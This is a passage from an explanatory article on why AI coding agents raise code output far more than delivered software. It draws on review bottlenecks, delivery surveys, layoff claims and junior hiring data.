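Chen and Stratton attribute most of the shortfall to code review. In the August version, reviews took 49% longer and requests for revision nearly doubled, according to the French news report *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*. In the November version, the time from submission to approval rose 56%, and reviewers left 39% more comments per change.

In the paper's model, engineers divide their time between writing code and reviewing it. An agent makes writing faster but may lower the quality of what engineers submit. Reviewers then have more pull requests to read, and each one takes longer.

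Suppose the booking company's engineers submit 40 pull requests a week, and each takes an hour to review. With agents they submit 50, but more of them need a second look, so each takes an hour and a quarter on average. Reviewing all 50 would take 62.5 hours. If reviewers still have only 40 hours, they can review 32 pull requests, down from 40 before the company had agents. If the company moves 17 hours a week from coding to review, they can review about 46, or 15% more than before.

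Firms in the study seem to have moved people from coding to reviewing. According to Woodruff, the researchers estimate that time spent coding fell by 22.7% and time spent reviewing rose by 43.4%.

Longer pull requests can't explain much of the extra reviewing. The number of lines rose by 44% and the number of pull requests by 36%, so the average pull request grew by only about 6%. Lower quality is one possible explanation, and stricter rules are another. One of the 21 engineers whom Chen and Stratton interviewed said that AI-written changes had caused outages at their company, which now requires a senior engineer to approve such code. Another, quoted in Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article, worked on a project where only one person could approve changes and could look at the engineer's work about once a week. More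 code would have lengthened the review queue there even if it had no defects.

The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after adoption, so reviewers may have been catching the extra faults. Woodruff had expected teams to start approving code without reading it, and he took this as evidence that he was wrong about most teams. But he points out that companies that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than others, and that the study has no data on outages.

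The company that He and colleagues followed coped instead by having people review a smaller share of pull requests. Both responses are plausible, and companies that cut the share reviewed by people can easily go unnoticed in an average over hundreds of firms.

### More releases, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues found an even larger gap between code and finished software among developers on GitHub. As mentioned earlier, code rose eightfold and releases rose 20% with agents that work alongside the developer. Developers who also used agents that work unattended wrote about 17 times as much code. They made 2.8 times as many commits, opened 2.5 times as many pull requests and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but made only 1.3 times as many releases.

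To estimate these effects, the researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They didn't use developers from the same year because many may have been using AI without leaving a public trace. As a check, they applied the method to two programming tools that don't involve AI and found very small effects.

These gains are much larger than Chen and Stratton's, partly because Demirer and colleagues averaged each developer's percentage gain, giving an occasional contributor as much weight as a full-time professional. Less active developers gained more, which raises this average. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. Demirer and colleagues also measured people known to have used the tools, whereas Chen and Stratton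 measured whole firms.

The 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases are also hard to compare because they describe different groups. The researchers could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers who had made at least one in the weeks before adoption, about a tenth of those who adopted unattended agents. People who regularly release software may have gained less from agents at every stage.

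The researchers also found that the number of new apps has risen sharply since mid-2025 on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store. It rose less on Google Play and hardly changed on SourceForge, a site for open-source programs. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need longer to find the good ones.

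App stores leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, such as the booking system. Chen and Stratton's data are more relevant to that kind of software, although a resolved issue doesn't show that any hotel uses the result.

### Other evidence on delivery

DORA, a Google research programme, surveys people in software teams about how they work and how well they deliver. Its September 2025 report used answers from nearly 5,000 people, according to Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. According to Harvey (2025) in *DORA 2025*, the report found that AI improves throughput, the rate at which teams deliver changes, but often reduces stability, meaning that more releases fail or need urgent repair.

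DORA had previously linked AI to slower delivery, but TechTarget reports that this link had disappeared by 2025. Harvey told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput improved before stability, because companies always feel pressure to move faster. DORA's results are correlations from a survey, and they describe the tools of mid-2025. They also seem to conflict with the steady number of bug reports in Chen and Stratton's data, but both could be right, since a bad release can cause an hour of failures and a hurried rollback but only one bug report.

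Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, found in its own data that developers with AI assistants completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but their organizations' delivery measures stayed flat.

A larger set of records comes from CircleCI, which automatically builds and tests code whenever someone changes it. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* summarizes the company's analysis of more than 28 million of these runs. The average team's throughput rose 59% in a year, but most of the gain went to the top 5% of teams. If twenty teams each had 100 runs a month, the average would rise by 59% even if only one team increased its runs, to 1,280, and the other nineteen didn't change.

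That pattern could also affect the other studies. If a few companies have reorganized their work around agents and most have only bought licences, an average gain of 14% describes neither group well. But CircleCI's figures don't isolate the effect of AI, and a team can run its tests far more often without releasing more software.

These sources agree that gains shrink between writing code and delivering it. Their estimates of the gain that remains at delivery range from nothing measurable to 30%, and they disagree about whether quality suffers.

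### What announced layoffs reveal

If agents had taken over much of the job and companies wanted no more software than before, companies would need far fewer engineers. In the August version of their paper, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in all staff, counted through LinkedIn, and of more than 13.8% in engineers, counted through activity in Jellyfish.

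The limit for engineers is loose, since a firm with 100 engineers could have lost 13 and stayed within it. But it still restricts how much of engineers' work agents could have replaced by March 2026. If output had risen by the full 12% and the number of engineers had fallen by the full 13.8%, each remaining engineer would have finished only about 30% more work. Both extremes are unlikely, so the real gain was probably well below that.

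Some companies have nevertheless announced large job cuts and attributed them to AI. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor examined several of these cases and found other causes in each.

- Block, the company behind Cash App, announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, and its founder said AI had made smaller teams possible. The company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure.
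- Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April, mainly citing AI. An investor had been campaigning for cost cuts, and 150 of the lost jobs were in the augmented reality division, across many roles. Cuts caused by coding agents would more likely have fallen on programmers throughout the company.
- Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May while announcing deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Journalists connected the two, but the chief executive said that none of the cuts had to do with AI.

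Official filings also mention AI very rarely. Since March 2025, companies that report mass layoffs in New York have had to say whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers affected across the state. Companies might prefer not to tell a regulator that they replaced people with AI, so the true number could be higher. But some companies have a motive to exaggerate AI's role in public. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasizing AI because it sounds better than money trouble.

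In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor also cite, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of what AI would do, and only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. This helps explain the gap between announcements and results, because a layoff can be connected to AI even when no agent has taken over any of the work.

### Fewer openings for beginners

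AI may affect hiring more than layoffs. A company that fires an experienced engineer pays severance and loses knowledge of the system that it needs to direct and check its agents. Leaving a junior post empty costs much less. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found AI affects employment through "slower hiring rather than increased separations". In that study, junior employment fell while senior employment kept growing.

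The most recent large figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used American payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026. The paper found no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. This gap has kept widening, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

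The 19% covers all exposed occupations, not just software development, so it doesn't measure the fall in junior programming jobs specifically. It also measures how far employment in exposed jobs has fallen behind employment in less exposed jobs. If employment in less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, a 19% gap would mean that employment in exposed jobs had fallen by about 11%.

A loss concentrated among beginners fits what agents do well, because newcomers often get small, well-specified tasks, which are among the easiest to hand to an agent. A senior engineer who finds the cause of wrong dates and negotiates with the accounting team is harder to replace. But companies could also be hiring fewer beginners because they expect better agents next year, or because they hired too many people during the pandemic. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford policy brief, concludes only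 that the difficult market for new graduates "may be partly due to AI".

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives from across the economy, who on the whole expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies mostly expected to cut routine clerical jobs, and smaller ones expected to add technical jobs.

These employment figures make it unlikely that many companies have found they can do without most of their engineers. They don't measure the share of an engineer's work that agents can do, because a company whose agents do a third of the work its engineers used to do may keep all its engineers and build more.

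### Whether the shortfall will last

Companies often do worse for a while after they adopt a new technology, because they have to reorganize before they benefit from it. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in American factories that used industrial AI between 2017 and 2021. Productivity and profits fell at first and rose later, and older firms suffered most of the early losses. Software companies may adjust faster than factories, because they mainly have to change who reviews what rather than rearrange machines and stock.

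Jellyfish suggested similar reasons when the first version of Chen and Stratton's study appeared in January 2026. It said that many companies had only recently adopted the tools, and that some were using them on old bugs and maintenance instead of features for customers. Jellyfish sells software for measuring this kind of progress, so it has an interest in telling customers that the gains are still to come. But the rise in resolved issues between the August and November versions is consistent with firms adjusting.

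Many teams haven't yet changed how they plan reviews. LeadDev quotes Josh King, the chief technology officer of an AI firm, as saying that one of the firm's projects used to have three or four pull requests open at once and now has more than 20. He estimates that review has become about half of a developer's job, but says many teams still treat it as the last step. The booking company could agree on a feature's design before an agent starts, ask for smaller changes, and let more than one person approve them.

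Other parts of the bottleneck will be harder to remove. In Chen and Stratton's November data, people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews. A company can't hire such people, because they learn its code by working on it. If the company stops hiring beginners, it will have fewer of these reviewers in ten years. About 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

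The model by Demirer and colleagues gives a reason why even unlimited code may not help much. With their elasticity of 0.25, and if people's effort at the next stage stays the same, the most that stage can gain from unlimited code is

maximum gain = (1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ measures how strongly the next stage responds to a little more code. If 10% more code leads to about 5% more commits, θ is 0.5 and unlimited code would raise commits by only 26%. If it leads to about 9% more, the limit is 2.15 times as many. Each later stage then reduces the gain again. But the limit disappears if AI can also do the later stage without a person's help, and the researchers expect much to depend on whether future models write code that needs less review.

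In Chen and Stratton's simulation, according to Woodruff, software output rises 58% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays as slow as it is now, but rises 341% if review speeds up as much as coding. These are model results, not forecasts. The larger increase would require people to want that much more software, and evidence from the app stores suggests they might not.

Woodruff worries that the larger number will push companies to speed up review by letting one model approve another model's work, rather than by making smaller changes and writing better tests. Approval times would look the same either way, and a company that let models approve changes might not discover for months that nobody understood what it had released.
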